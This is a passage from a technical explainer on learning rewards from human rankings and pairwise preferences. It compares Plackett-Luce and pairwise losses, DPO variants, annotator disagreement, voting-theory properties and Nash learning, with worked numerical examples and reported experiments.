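The same calculation matters when a developer mixes rankings of different lengths. If the loss adds up all the pairs, a ranking of nine answers has six times as much influence as a ranking of four, although it contains only three times as much information. For equally good answers, each pair from the longer ranking should have half the weight of a pair from the shorter one.

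The last column of the table shows that the Plackett-Luce loss makes better use of the same rankings, but only slightly for short lists. Zhu and colleagues prove more generally that both methods converge to the true rewards and that the Plackett-Luce loss is at least as precise once there is enough data. They assume that the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In their simulations, which used 10 to 500 rankings of four or nine answers, the Plackett-Luce estimates had smaller errors as the number of rankings grew, and the gap was wider for nine answers.

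Zhu and colleagues' guarantees for limited data seem to favour the pairwise loss, because the error bound for the Plackett-Luce loss grows with the number of answers in each ranking. They think this probably comes from a loose proof rather than a real disadvantage.

A more precise reward model still does not ensure good answers. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which choosing the one with the highest estimated reward gives, on average, a reward at least 0.1 below that of the best answer, however many comparisons there are. This happens because an answer can look best when the data contain little information about it. They therefore subtract a margin for uncertainty from each estimated reward before choosing.

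### Which pairs can we leave out?

Training a reward model only on comparisons between neighbours in a ranking saves computation but gives the wrong rewards, even though these comparisons imply all the others. For example, the ranking ABC would become "A over B" and "B over C", without "A over C".

In the running example, A is directly above B in ABC and CAB, which have a total probability of 50/105, and B is directly above A in BAC and CBA, which total 29/105. The odds are therefore 50 to 29, or about 1.7 to 1, instead of 2 to 1. They are too low because the rule discards the rankings in which C comes between A and B, and ACB, with probability 20/105, is more likely than BCA, with 6/105. The fitted strengths are about 2.9, 1.8 and 1, and more data would not correct them.

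Other selections have different effects:

| Pairs kept from each ranking | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 70 to 35 = 2.0 |
| Top answer against each of the others | 60 to 30 = 2.0 |
| Neighbours | 50 to 29 = 1.7 |
| Last answer against each of the others | 30 to 11 = 2.7 |
| Top answer against last | 20 to 6 = 3.3 |

Azari Soufiani and colleagues used all the pairs when they proposed rank breaking for the Plackett-Luce model in 2013, and again in 2014 for random utility models with symmetric noise. In 2016 Khetan and Oh found other selections of pairs that give the right rewards under the Plackett-Luce model, and Zhao and Xia proved that there are no others. In these selections, if we compare the answer in a given place with one answer below it, we must compare it with every answer below it and give all these comparisons the same weight. The weight can differ from place to place,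 and it can be zero for some places.

The Plackett-Luce model fills a ranking from the top, and the odds of choosing A over B are the same at every stage where both remain. Comparing the chosen answer with all the remaining ones preserves these odds. If we instead keep only some of the remaining answers, based on where they are ranked later, we select the data by outcome.

Which pairs to take from a ranking depends on the noise distribution. For Thurstone's normal noise, Zhao and Xia prove that only the full set of pairs, equally weighted, gives correct estimates. Comparing only the top answer with each of the others is therefore slightly biased for the normal model, although it is correct for Plackett-Luce.

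Developers can also weight a pair according to which two items it contains, as long as the weight is the same whichever item wins. In simulations with ten items, Zhao and Xia gave more weight to pairs with similar strengths. With many rankings, this was more accurate than Khetan and Oh's method but slower. A method that repeatedly refines an estimate using the full Plackett-Luce likelihood was even more accurate, but slower still.

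### When the rankings do not follow the Plackett-Luce model

So far we have assumed that the Plackett-Luce model is true. If it is not, the two losses can settle on different rewards, even with unlimited data. Groups 1 and 2 from the first section have the same pairwise probabilities but different rankings, and fitting them gives the following strengths for A, B and C:

| | Pairwise loss | Plackett-Luce loss |
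|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 4.6, 2.6, 1 |
| Group 2 | 4, 2, 1 | 3.0, 1.5, 1 |

The Plackett-Luce loss depends on the whole ranking, unlike the pairwise loss. However, it gives C a relatively higher reward in group 2, where nobody ranks C first, than in group 1, where three of the fifteen annotators do.

To see why, consider three answers with equal rewards. The Plackett-Luce loss pushes the first by +2/3, the second by +1/6 and the third by −5/6, so falling from second to third lowers the push twice as much as falling from first to second. The pairwise loss pushes them by +1, 0 and −1, so both steps count equally. C comes last for ten annotators in group 1 and for seven in group 2, and under the Plackett-Luce loss these last places outweigh its three first places.

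The same thing happens with the near-copies described earlier, where every pair splits evenly but A is always either first or last. The pairwise loss gives all three answers the same reward, whereas the Plackett-Luce loss gives A only 0.78 times the strength of each copy. The Plackett-Luce loss's emphasis on avoiding last place can be a disadvantage if we want to find people's favourite answer. It estimates rewards more precisely when its assumptions hold, but the pairwise loss assumes only that the model is right about pairwise probabilities.

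### Direct preference optimization on rankings

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. It starts from the usual RLHF goal of maximizing the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the language model before this training. A number β sets the size of the penalty.

The language model that achieves this goal best gives each answer a probability π proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β), where π_ref is the answer's probability under the reference model. If we solve for the reward, we get

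r = β log(π / π_ref) + β log Z,

where Z is a total over all possible answers to the prompt. Nobody can compute Z in practice, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. DPO puts the remaining part into the pairwise loss and adjusts the language model directly. It can do this precisely because comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each prompt.

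The same substitution works for rankings. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that Z cancels at every stage of the Plackett-Luce product, and that with two answers the loss reduces to ordinary DPO. An answer's strength becomes (π / π_ref)^β. Suppose β = 1 and training has doubled the probability of A, left B unchanged and halved C. The strengths are then 4 to 2 to 1, and the loss for the ranking ABC is −log(8/21). With β = 0.1, the model would have to increase A's probability relative to B's by a factor of 2^10 = 1,024 to give A the same 2 to 1 odds over B.

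*Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) uses this loss to train models on ranked captions for videos. Other methods change it to suit the data they have:

- *STAIF* (2026), which trains language models to follow complex instructions, compares one good answer with several bad ones that have no order among themselves. It keeps only the first stage of the Plackett-Luce product. If a full ranking is available, this discards a lot: with four equally good answers, the top choice alone requires about 2.6 times as many judgments for the same precision.
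- *Mult-DPO* (2026) deals with recommendations in which a user likes several items but does not rank them. The Plackett-Luce probability of such a set is a sum over all the orders its items could have had, and the paper calls the resulting loss infeasible even for sets of moderate size.
- *Listwise Preference Alignment Optimization for Tail Item Recommendation* (2025) multiplies the pairwise probabilities of the accepted item against each rejected one, and justifies this by assuming that they are independent.

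In the running example, that last product gives A a probability of 2/3 × 4/5 = 8/15 of being the favourite, while the Plackett-Luce model gives 4/7, so the independence assumption is wrong. But as a loss, the product compares the top item with all the others, which is one of the selections that Zhao and Xia's theorem allows. Training with it can still recover the right rewards if users choose the accepted item from the whole set according to Luce's rule.

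Another method, LiPO, has a different aim and weights each pair by its contribution to a measure of the final ranking's quality, according to *Follow the Winners* (2026). If these weights depend on both answers' places in the annotator's ranking, they will generally break Zhao and Xia's rule. LiPO might then produce better rankings by its chosen measure but get the sizes of the reward differences wrong.

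### Experiments with pairs and rankings

The cleanest way to compare the two losses is to apply both to the same rankings. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (*Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, 2026) did this with a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. Instead of asking people, they had GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can interpret images, rank three, four or five pictures of the scene by how close the robot was to completing its task. They then trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train the robot.

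Katkuri and colleagues included two methods that show the model only two pictures at a time. One prompts it directly for a preference, and the other, RL-VLM-F, prompts it to analyse the pictures first. Each method got four pairs or rankings per round of training. The team repeated every experiment five times with different random starting points and tested each trained robot in 20 attempts. The table shows the average success rates.

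| Training method | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce, 3 pictures | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings split into pairs, 3 pictures | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Plackett-Luce, 4 pictures | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings split into pairs, 4 pictures | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Plackett-Luce, 5 pictures | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rankings split into pairs, 5 pictures | 89% | 47% | 7% |
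| Direct choice between 2 pictures | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| RL-VLM-F, 2 pictures | 92% | 39% | 28% |

Splitting the rankings into pairs did better than Plackett-Luce in six of the nine direct comparisons. However, the largest difference favored Plackett-Luce. With five pictures, training with Plackett-Luce led to a button press in 26% of attempts, compared with 7% for the pairwise loss. Katkuri and colleagues take this as tentative evidence for keeping the whole ranking. The difference has a p-value of 0.045 on its own, but correcting for the nine comparisons raises it to 0.405, so chance could easily explain the difference.

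The results varied so much between runs that they could reveal only a very large difference. In another test on the drawer, with only one ranking of three pictures per round, robots trained with the pairwise loss succeeded 0%, 95%, 100%, 0% and 80% of the time in five runs. The average was 55%, compared with 49% for Plackett-Luce. Both losses can train a robot from a model's rankings, but the experiment doesn't show which is better.

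It also gives no clear evidence that rankings are better than single pairs. A ranking of five pictures implies ten comparisons, yet methods that used only two pictures at a time had two of the three highest scores on the drawer task, counting a tie. On the other two tasks, methods that used rankings scored highest, but the differences were again small compared with the variation between runs.

Katkuri and colleagues also describe work by Lee, Yi and Oh, who proved that longer rankings can reduce the data needed under the Plackett-Luce model. In their experiments, however, splitting the rankings into pairs was faster and worked better than the Plackett-Luce loss. This suggests that the theoretical advantage may not appear in practice, though it does not contradict Zhu and colleagues' theorem, which concerns large samples and rankings that fit the model.

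Some listwise methods have clearer reported gains over DPO. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) trains a language model to match a target distribution over several answers. Across six benchmarks, three language models trained this way had average accuracies of 46.2%, 40.0% and 63.3%, compared with 43.7%, 36.8% and 58.4% with DPO. But the method does not use the Plackett-Luce likelihood, and it combines several kinds of preference, such as preferences for different qualities in an answer. The gains could therefore come from the additional information in the targets instead of from the use of lists.

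### What developers use

Pairs appear to be more common than rankings, although it is hard to say by how much. Fang and colleagues say that human feedback on language models often consists of pairwise judgments, but they give no figure. The pairwise and Plackett-Luce losses are identical when annotators see only two answers at a time, so the choice between them matters only when annotators rank three or more. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues wrote that the method then in use for language models was to split rankings into pairs, as InstructGPT's developers had done. The Plackett-Luce versions of DPO come mostly from research papers on particular tasks.

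Researchers use pairs partly because people find long rankings difficult. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to ask for preferences among no more than seven options, and Katkuri and colleagues note that annotators may struggle to rank answers that differ only slightly. A model that does the ranking isn't limited by fatigue or the cost of an annotator's time. In the robot experiments, ranking five pictures took one request to the model, while RL-VLM-F needed two requests to compare one pair. Katkuri and colleagues say that earlier systems with vision-language models as judges still compared two outcomes at a time.

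## What happens when annotators disagree or preferences form cycles?

If a third of the annotators rank three answers ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, a reward model could learn any one annotator's ranking from that person's choices alone. But when a developer pools everyone's choices, they form the cycle from the second section: A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 2/3. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses this population to show that no reward model can agree with all three majorities, since it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). So data that no single reward fits can come from annotators who are all rational.

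With equal amounts of data on each pair, every answer wins half of its comparisons, and the pairwise loss is lowest when all three rewards are equal. The model then predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for the correct predictions of 2/3. Training a language model with these equal rewards leaves the relative probabilities of the three answers as they were in the reference model.

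If annotators compare some pairs more often than others, any of the three items can get the highest fitted strength. If they compare A with B and B with C but never A with C, the fitted strengths are 4, 2 and 1, as in the running example. The model then predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, although only a third do.

### What the fitted reward measures

As we saw with near-copies, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the answers by average win rate when annotators compare every pair equally often. This is also the order of the Borda count, because an answer's win rates add up to its Borda score, the average number of answers that people rank below it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves this using the condition that training stops when each answer's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its observed ones. An answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted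 total, so its observed total must be higher too. The link comes from a 2024 paper by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends it to DPO.

The Borda winner is not always the majority's favourite. If 60% of annotators rank the answers ABC and 40% rank them BCA, A's Borda score is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and B's is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. B gets the highest reward, and the model gives A only a 42% chance of beating B, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B.

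This result violates three conditions from voting theory. Majority consistency requires that an answer win if most people rank it first. Condorcet consistency requires that an answer win if it beats every other answer by a majority. Pairwise majority consistency requires that the rule return the ranking formed by the majorities, if there is one. In the example, most people rank A first, A beats both other answers by a majority, and the majorities form the ranking ABC, but the rewards rank the answers BAC.

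In 2024 Ge and colleagues showed that reward learning can even violate Pareto efficiency, the requirement that if everybody prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer ranks higher. According to Kim and colleagues, this failure concerns rewards computed by a formula with shared parameters. It can't happen when each answer has its own score and every pair has the same amount of data, because the answer everybody prefers always has the higher Borda score.

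Some people would defend B's victory. No annotator ranks B last, while 40% rank A last, so B may be the better compromise if everyone has to see the same answer.

### When the voting failures disappear

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works well in practice if it breaks these conditions. Their explanation is that developers usually have only one person label each comparison, so every observed win rate is 0 or 1. An answer's win rates then add up to the number of answers it beats, which is its score under a voting method called the Copeland rule. A reward model fitted to such labels satisfies Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency. A developer who has several labels for each comparison can get the same result by replacing them with the majority label. In the example above, A then beats both B and C and gets the highest reward.

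With one label per comparison, however, the guarantee applies to the labels, not the population. If a randomly chosen annotator judges each pair in the example, A wins both its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, and B wins both of its comparisons with probability 40%. In the other 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle. Using majority verdicts avoids this randomness, but a 51% majority then counts the same as a unanimous one.

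The fitted reward also differs from the average of people's rewards, which, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* points out, nobody can learn from anonymous choices. Imagine that 60% of people give A a reward 2 points above B's, and 40% give B a reward 4 points above A's. On average, B is 0.4 points ahead. But by the Bradley-Terry formula, the first group chooses A 88% of the time and the second 2% of the time, so A wins 54% of comparisons and gets the higher fitted reward. The second group's stronger feelings count for little because the logistic function is nearly flat at that point. (The average is only meaningful if one person's points are worth as much as another's.)

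### Which annotators produced the data?

Groups 1 and 2 from the first section have identical pairwise probabilities for three answers. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that comparisons can fail to distinguish such populations even with many more answers and unlimited data.

In one model, an annotator's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, such as relevance and style, and annotators differ in their weights. Suppose half of them have the weights β and the other half have −β. The two halves have opposite and equally strong preferences, so every comparison splits evenly. The data would be the same for any other β, or if everyone ignored the features and chose at random.

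Such a split can also go unnoticed in a larger population, because replacing any two equal groups that have opposite weights with another such pair of the same size doesn't change any pairwise probability.

Asking annotators to choose among three answers can reveal the split. Suppose half the annotators have strengths 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, and the other half have 1, 2 and 4. Each pairwise comparison then comes out 50-50 overall. But when annotators choose from all three, A and C each get 5/14 of the choices, the average of 4/7 and 1/7. B gets 2/7, or 28.6%, instead of the 33.3% it would get if everyone chose at random. The difference is small, so we would need about 750 choices to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level.

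Chidambaram and colleagues restate a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues under which such choices determine the whole distribution of weights. Each annotator only has to pick a favourite from three or more answers once, provided there are unlimited annotators. The theorem also assumes that:

- each annotator follows Luce's rule, with a reward that is linear in known features;
- the answers' features vary freely in every direction around zero;
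- the answers people see are unrelated to their preferences;
- very large weights are rare enough for the distribution's averages, average squares and higher powers to determine it.

The third assumption would fail if people compared answers to prompts they had written themselves and their interests were related to their tastes. The first two assumptions explain why the theorem doesn't conflict with the four-item example from the second section, in which two populations made the same choices from every set. That example had four fixed items and assumed nothing about how people value them, whereas here the linear formula connects choices among different answers.

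Chidambaram and colleagues also show that we can find one person's weights from pairs alone if that person judges enough varied ones. The number of pairs must grow with the number of features, and the proof uses exact choice probabilities, so in practice we would need many answers from each person. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) therefore go too far when they conclude, in their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that rankings of three or more responses are necessary to identify the mixture. The obstacle is having too few comparisons per annotator, or not knowing which comparisons came from the same one.

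### Learning several types of annotator

Chidambaram and colleagues use this idea in EM-DPO, which trains one language model for each type of annotator without labels showing who belongs to which type. It first uses each annotator's choices to estimate the probability that they belong to each type. It then trains each type's model on everyone's choices, weighted by these probabilities, and repeats both steps.

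For example, an annotator might prefer A to B and A to C in separate comparisons. The first type, with strengths 4, 2, 1 for A, B and C, would make both choices with probability 2/3 × 4/5 = 8/15. The second, with strengths 1, 2, 4, would do so with probability 1/3 × 1/5 = 1/15. We can multiply these probabilities because the model assumes that an annotator's choices are independent given their type. If the types are equally common, the annotator belongs to the first with probability 8/9.

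To test the value of a third option, the researchers simulated people who each had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each person chose one phrase from either two or three options. The table shows how often the best available model for each personality picked the preferred phrase in test pairs.

| Training method | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
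| DPO, one model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choices from two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third option improved accuracy for the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, though part of the improvement may come from each choice ruling out two options instead of one. Accuracy for these personalities still stayed far below what was possible with known types and plenty of data. For the third personality, one model for everyone did better than EM-DPO.

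A second test simulated people from four countries answering opinion polls, with 32 questions per person. EM-DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO for Britain and Pakistan and less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico, with differences of 0.7 to 2.9 percentage points.

Having a separate model for each type doesn't help if the developer doesn't know a new user's type. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore train a single model to minimize the largest regret of any type, where a type's regret is the reward it loses by not having its own model. Training repeatedly gives more weight to whichever type has the most regret. In the country data, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO. In the personality data, it was 3.44, compared with 4.14. These regrets are calculated using the models that EM-DPO trained, so they are only as reliable as its division into types.

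### Repeated questions and an option to abstain

If we only want to know what disagreement about one pair means, we need less than the full mixture. Besides the firm disagreement and the wavering described in the first section, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider people who have no preference. All three can produce the same 70% for A over B:

| Population | Two different people disagree | One person disagrees with their earlier answer |
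|---|---|---|
| 70% firmly prefer A, 30% firmly prefer B | 42% | 0% |
| Everyone picks A 70% of the time | 42% | 42% |
| 40% firmly prefer A, 60% have no preference and guess | 42% | 30% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that the difference between the two columns is half the variance, between people, of a score that runs from −1 for someone who always chooses B to 1 for someone who always chooses A. A developer can therefore measure stable disagreement by asking the same people twice, but also needs to let people abstain to find out how many have no preference.

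The three populations need different responses. If annotators firmly disagree, the developer has reason to give different people different answers. Random wavering is a reason to average over more labels, and if most people have no preference, the developer could ask a better question. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data that met its assumptions. Real annotators may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make wavering look like firm disagreement.

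### Sharing probability in proportion

Kim and colleagues work with anonymous pairs and accept that these leave uncertainty about the population. They want a language model to give each answer about as often as people rank it first. As the second section showed, the share of people who rank an answer first can't exceed that answer's lowest pairwise probability. In the running example, this ceiling is 2/3 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/5 for C.

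Their method makes each answer's probability proportional to its ceiling. The ceilings add up to 6/5, so A gets 5/9, B gets 5/18 and C gets 1/6. Every answer gets at least 5/6 of its true share, whatever the population. For example, C gets 1/6 when 1/5 of group 1 rank C first, and B gets 5/18 when 1/3 of group 2 rank B first.

Kim and colleagues prove that with M answers, no method based on pairs can always guarantee each answer more than 2/M of its share. Their method reaches this limit by dividing each answer's ceiling by the sum of all M ceilings. The ceilings of any two answers add up to at most one, so that sum is at most M/2, and each answer gets at least 2/M of its share.

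Proportionality conflicts with majority rule. If 60% of people prefer one of two answers, Condorcet consistency requires the model to always give that answer, while proportionality requires it to give the other answer 40% of the time. Kim and colleagues add a setting that moves the model gradually from proportionality to Condorcet consistency.

In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the method's most proportional setting gave every film at least 49% of its share of first places, while ordinary reward maximization gave some films nothing. The proportional setting had a lower win rate against a randomly chosen film, 60% compared with 78%. That measure favors reward maximization, which picks the Borda winner, by definition the film with the best average win rate.

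The results were weaker with language models. In a test with ten colours as possible answers, the least well represented colour got 9% of its share, although the theoretical minimum is 20% when the model follows the method exactly. In two tests with only two kinds of answer, where the pairs completely determine the shares, the figures were 14% and 50%, compared with 13% and 38% for ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues note that the measurements in these tests were noisy because a language model sorted the answers into kinds.

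### Sets of rewards that match the pairwise shares

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces a single reward with a weighted set of rewards. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every two answers, the total weight of the rewards that favour one answer equals the share of annotators who prefer it. For example, three equally weighted rewards, one for each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, are calibrated for the cycle in which 2/3 of annotators prefer A to B, 2/3 prefer B to C and 2/3 prefer C to A.

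Halpern and colleagues do not try to recover the real annotators' preferences. In the running example, the four rankings in group 1 give one calibrated set and the four in group 2 give another. If a developer trained a language model for each reward in a set and picked one of the models at random for each request, users would get C 20% of the time with the first set and never with the second. The researchers acknowledge that calibration on pairs doesn't ensure that each option is ranked first the right share of the time.

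Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, because a fast method would also let us determine which tables belong to the linear ordering polytope. But an approximately calibrated set can be small. If we draw k annotators at random and use their rewards, the average squared error in the pairwise shares is at most 1/(4k). With 25 rewards, the typical error is therefore at most ten percentage points, however many annotators there are.

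Halpern and colleagues trained one reward model at a time, each on the errors left by the previous ones. They used four data sets with several judgments per comparison, in which the majority's average share ranged from 63% to 84%. In many cases, two to four reward models predicted how judgments would split on new prompts better than any single deterministic reward could, and improvement slowed after about six models.

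This comparison favours the method less than it seems to, because a deterministic reward predicts that everyone prefers the higher-scoring answer. For the 2/3 cycle, a reward that ranks the answers ABC has an average squared error of 0.222, while the Bradley-Terry fit, which predicts 50% for every pair, has an error of 0.028. So a single reward model can predict the shares fairly well if we read its scores as probabilities. But it doesn't show which groups hold opposing views, and a language model that maximizes the reward won't reflect the minority's preferences.

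### Preference models and Nash learning

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues write that RLHF relies on two approximations, one of which is replacing pairwise preferences with a separate reward for each answer. A general preference model avoids this approximation. It takes a prompt and two answers and returns the probability that people prefer the first, without scoring either answer, so it can represent any table of pairwise probabilities, including those with cycles.

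Without scores, there is no highest reward to aim for. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a policy, meaning a probability for each answer, that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the 2/3 cycle, let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. Against an opponent that always answers A, this policy wins with probability

a/2 + b/3 + 2c/3.

Since a + b + c = 1, the model wins at least half the time against an opponent that always answers A only if c is at least as large as b. Doing so against an opponent that always answers B requires a to be at least as large as c, and against one that always answers C, b must be at least as large as a. All three must therefore be 1/3. A model that answers A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10% would lose 58% of comparisons against an opponent that always answers C.

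If one answer beats all the others by a majority, Nash learning always gives that answer, even if the majority is only 51%. In the running example, it gives A every time, as reward maximization does. Nash learning therefore solves the problem of cycles but can still ignore minorities.

Nash learning can also give surprising results when a cycle is unequal. Suppose 45% of annotators rank the answers ABC, 10% BCA and 45% CAB. Then p(A,B) = 0.9, p(B,C) = 0.55 and p(C,A) = 0.55. In a three-answer cycle, Nash learning gives each answer a probability proportional to how far the preference probability between the other two is from one half. That distance is 0.4 for A and B and 0.05 for each of the other pairs, so C gets 80% and A and B get 10% each, even though as many annotators rank A first as rank C first.

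Kim and colleagues show that a group can exploit this by misreporting its preferences. In their example, three groups of almost equal size each favour a different answer and are evenly split on the other two. If the third group pretends to rank B above A, it creates a cycle in which B has a clear lead over A and the other leads are tiny. Nash learning then gives C, the third group's favourite, nearly 100% of the probability. Under the proportional method, the same lie raises C's probability only from about 33% to about 38%.

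Simple training methods can fail to find the Nash policy because they can keep cycling from A to C to B and back. Raheja and Pochhi mention the EGPO algorithm, whose final policy converges. In the film experiment, Nash learning won 77% of comparisons with a random film, slightly less than reward maximization, and it also gave some films no probability.

### Separating scores from cycles

We can also keep the scores and add a correction for cycles. For three answers, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero in a Bradley-Terry table. In any other table, we can subtract a third of their sum from each to get differences between scores, and the amount we subtract is the cyclic part.

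Scores alone account for the running example, while the 2/3 cycle has only a cyclic part, which is 0.69 per pair. For the population with 45%, 10% and 45%, the logarithms are 2.20, 0.20 and 0.20. Their average, 0.87, is the cyclic part, which leaves scores of 1.33 for A, 0.67 for C and 0 for B. This split shows a developer how much of the table a single reward would miss, but the developer still has to decide which answers to give.

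One way to decide is to use a Markov chain, a process that moves at random from one answer to another. From the current answer, we pick one of the others at random and move to it with a probability equal to the share of people who prefer it to the current one. Over many steps, the fraction of time spent on each answer approaches a fixed value. With Bradley-Terry preferences, these fractions are proportional to the strengths, so the running example gives 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The 2/3 cycle gives 1/3 for each answer.

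The table compares the methods for the population with 45%, 10% and 45%.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators who rank it first | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| Highest fitted reward | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nash learning | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Markov chain | 48% | 18% | 34% |
| Proportional to ceilings | 45% | 10% | 45% |

All four methods use the same pairwise probabilities. They differ because they are designed for different aims, so better data would not determine which one to use. The proportional method is exact here because the table lies on the surface of the ranking-consistent solid, where the ceilings add up to one.

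Models that can represent every table of pairwise probabilities can also represent tables that no distribution over rankings could produce. If p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) are all 0.9, Nash learning and the Markov chain give each answer 1/3, just as they do for the 2/3 cycle. We can detect the problem from the ceilings on each answer's probability of being ranked first, since each ceiling is 0.1 and they sum to 0.3, while the probabilities must sum to 1. Such a table may reflect errors in the preference model, or annotators who judge different pairs by different qualities. In either case, we can't interpret the output as the views of a population with fixed rankings.

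### The case for a single reward

A single reward has practical advantages. To compare 16 candidate answers, a reward model scores each one once, whereas a preference model needs 120 comparisons to cover every pair, or 240 to cover each pair in both orders. A set of rewards multiplies the amount of training, and if each reward has its own language model, the developer has to store and run all of them.

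Scores also make better use of scarce data, because there are far fewer scores than pairwise probabilities to estimate. With scores, comparisons of A with B and B with C help predict the preference between A and C, while a preference model without scores has to rely on what it has learned from other pairs. The score-based prediction can be wrong, as in the cycle at the start of this section, but it will often be right if most people judge answers by the same standard.

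Giving each answer a single reward fits preferences less well when cycles are more common or stronger. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with probability 0.55 each, equal rewards predict 0.5 for every pair, which is off by only five percentage points. Clear cycles were uncommon in most of the experiments on people described earlier, although those experiments used gambles, not answers to prompts. Xiao and colleagues cite a proof that some cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows, even with three annotators. But this doesn't make cycles common among any particular three answers. If three annotators each choose one of the six orders of A, B and C at random, the majority preferences form a cycle with probability 1/18.

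Disagreement can cause problems even when there are no cycles and the model fits the pairs well. In the running example, the Bradley-Terry model predicts every pair perfectly, but a language model that maximizes its reward still gives A to the third of annotators who prefer B to A. Developers can limit this while still using a single reward, either by keeping the language model close to its reference model or by sampling answers in proportion to their strengths.
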